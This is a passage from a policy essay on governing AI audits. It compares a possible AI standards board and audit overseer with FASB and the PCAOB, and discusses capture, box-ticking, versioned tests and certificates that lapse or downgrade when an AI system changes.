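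The paper argues convincingly that fixed test content will become outdated quickly. It is much less specific about the board, leaving its funding, powers and membership to a coalition of companies, auditors, regulators and others. Those details will decide whether the board is independent.

FASB is also only one part of the accountants' arrangement. It writes rules for companies but does not supervise auditors, although Manheim and colleagues say it also sets rules on what auditors must report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

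### An overseer modelled on the PCAOB

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Until then, the American accounting profession had largely regulated the auditors of public companies itself, and the AICPA wrote the auditing standards. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes the standards they follow, inspects their work and punishes serious failures. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

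One proposal is to create a similar overseer for AI, which would license auditors, examine their working papers and repeat some of their tests. Its inspectors could discover, for example, that an auditor had approved a filter after looking only at the developer's slides, even if the published report looked thorough. The federal centre in the draft Great American AI Act would have some of these powers.

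Because the industry is small, an overseer of AI audits could inspect every major audit of a frontier developer each year, whereas the PCAOB has to sample from thousands. But it would have to recruit from the same few hundred experts who do the audits, so many of its inspectors would have friends and former colleagues at the firms they inspected.

The PCAOB's funding arrangement would be worth copying. Its money comes mainly from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't withdraw its funding.

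Inspectors can leak secrets, just as test designers can. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff used confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. They could then improve the paperwork for those audits. An AI auditor who knew which tests the overseer would repeat could do the same, so the overseer would have to keep its selection secret.

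An overseer can check only whether an auditor followed the rules. If the rules don't define an acceptable level of risk, the overseer can't supply one. AI would therefore need both an overseer and a body that sets standards, as FASB does for accounting. Setting the standards would likely be the harder job.

### Fixed rules for auditors and changing tests

The main reply to the complaint that AI standards become outdated too quickly is that standard-setters could settle the lasting rules once and revise the tests separately. For example, an auditor should not own shares in the client, whichever model the client is selling. The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result will also make as much sense in ten years as it does now.

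This reply works well for independence but less well for access, because what an auditor needs to see depends on the technology. A few years ago, hardly anyone would have thought to demand a model's chain of thought. If future models stop reasoning in readable text, a rule that guarantees access to the chain of thought will no longer help auditors.

Disclosure rules also go out of date, though more slowly than test scores. A 2022 report on a chatbot could reasonably have omitted the harness and the token budget. A standard-setter could avoid rewriting its rules often by requiring auditors to disclose every condition that would materially change the result, and then updating a list of examples.

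METR has shown how to revise a test while keeping some comparability with earlier results. When it expanded the set of tasks behind its time-horizon estimates and moved to new testing software, it gave the test a new version number and re-evaluated models on the new version. A standards board could require both steps, because otherwise a developer could present a change in the test as a change in the model.

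The board could define the harm it wants to prevent and revise only the way auditors measure it. For example, a lasting criterion might be that a model must not enable a person without training to make a nerve agent. The questions and exercises used to check this could change every quarter. The criterion would still have to specify how much help is too much, but it would not become meaningless when models got better at exams.

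So the reply partly succeeds. Stable rules can make auditors more independent and their reports easier to compare, even if test content changes constantly. But they can't make a report conclusive, because even an honest auditor with full access could follow all of them and still have to write that nobody has agreed what result would be good enough.

**Capture** is the most serious objection to leaving the content to a board. Developers know most about their systems, so a board would need their help, and each quarterly revision would give them another chance to weaken the tests. Manheim and colleagues criticise industry-led standards but also want industry to take part in the board. They concede that a board alone would not solve this problem.

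Developers and certified companies are already taking part in writing standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes how the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that assessors can use. OpenAI also participates in the ISO/IEC committee on AI and a consortium led by NIST. KPMG, which has an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its AI agents, is joining the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1.

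None of this shows that anyone has weakened a standard. Companies with experience of building and using AI can spot requirements that sound good but don't work. Evaluators also have interests, since an access requirement that only large organisations can meet would protect existing evaluators from new competitors. A sensible board would limit each group's votes and publish both who proposed each change and dissenting members' reasons.

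Delay is harder to avoid if the board also consults widely. Manheim and colleagues want affected communities, companies, auditors and governments to have a continuing say, but they also want rapid updates. A board could do both by letting a small technical panel issue urgent changes that expire after, say, six months unless the full board approves them.

Even established criteria take time to change. In October 2026, the AICPA opened a consultation on revising its SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). Comments are open until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). That is not slow for a profession in which thousands of accountants must apply the same rules, but AIUC will probably have updated AIUC-1 at least once before the comment period ends.

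Any standard that auditors can apply quickly risks encouraging box-ticking. If a rule sets a maximum risk score, developers have a reason to get as close to it as they can without exceeding it. If a rule requires a risk register, developers will produce one, and an auditor may check only that it exists, not whether it lists the right risks. The auditors of online platforms did much the same when they checked procedures for systemic risk.

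Quarterly revisions to the standard would make it harder to prepare for a particular test, but they could also keep auditors so busy learning new requirements that they had little time to think. Reserving part of each audit for problems the auditor chooses to investigate would be a better protection. An overseer could then ask what the auditor had done with that time.

### Certificates that follow the system

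Frequent revisions to a standard don't help if a company's certificate covers last year's version of its product. Fieldguide, an audit software maker that supports AIUC-1's quarterly retests, argues that a year-old pass is very weak evidence about the system in use today.

The arithmetic shows how much the interval between tests matters. Suppose a company makes an important change to its AI agent once every 30 days on average, at random times. If auditors test the agent every *T* days, the average share of the time during which customers are using the exact version that passed is

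(1 − e^(−T/30)) / (T/30)

The certificate would describe the current agent about 8% of the time with a test every 365 days, and about 31% of the time with a test every 91 days. Quarterly testing is much better than annual testing, but the certificate would still be out of date more than two-thirds of the time.

A certificate that lapsed whenever the system changed would hardly ever be valid, because the system would probably change before the assessment ended. The Cloud Security Alliance guide puts a typical AIUC-1 assessment at about four to eight weeks. An agent that changes this often has a 39% chance of staying the same through a four-week assessment and a 15% chance through an eight-week one.

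A live certificate would need to distinguish between changes. It would identify the model, its tools, its instructions and the settings of its filters, and the auditor would agree in advance what should happen when any of them changed. An illustrative set of rules might look like this:

| Event | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| The company changes the colour of the chat window | None |
| It urgently fixes a security flaw | The certificate stays valid for 14 days while the auditor tests the fix |
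| It gives the agent a new tool or relaxes a filter | The certificate drops to a lower grade until the auditor has tested the affected parts |
| It replaces the underlying model | The certificate lapses until a new assessment |
| Researchers publish a new method of attack | The auditor tests the agent against it by a fixed date |

Urgent fixes need their own rule because a company would have a reason to leave a flaw in place if fixing it immediately ended the certificate. A lower grade is useful when most of the old evidence still applies. For example, if an agent gains access to customers' email, the auditor's earlier work on its billing advice may still be sound, but the auditor needs to repeat the tests for data leaks.

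Companies would have to report their own changes, and some would be tempted to describe a relaxed filter as routine maintenance. Auditors could compare these reports with software logs and make unannounced checks for changes to the model, its filters and its instructions.

Customers would also need a public register that showed the current grade, the version tested, the date of the last test and any overdue test. To avoid a repeat of TRUSTe's skipped reviews, the certificate would lapse by default on the day a retest was due, and only a new result from the auditor could restore it.
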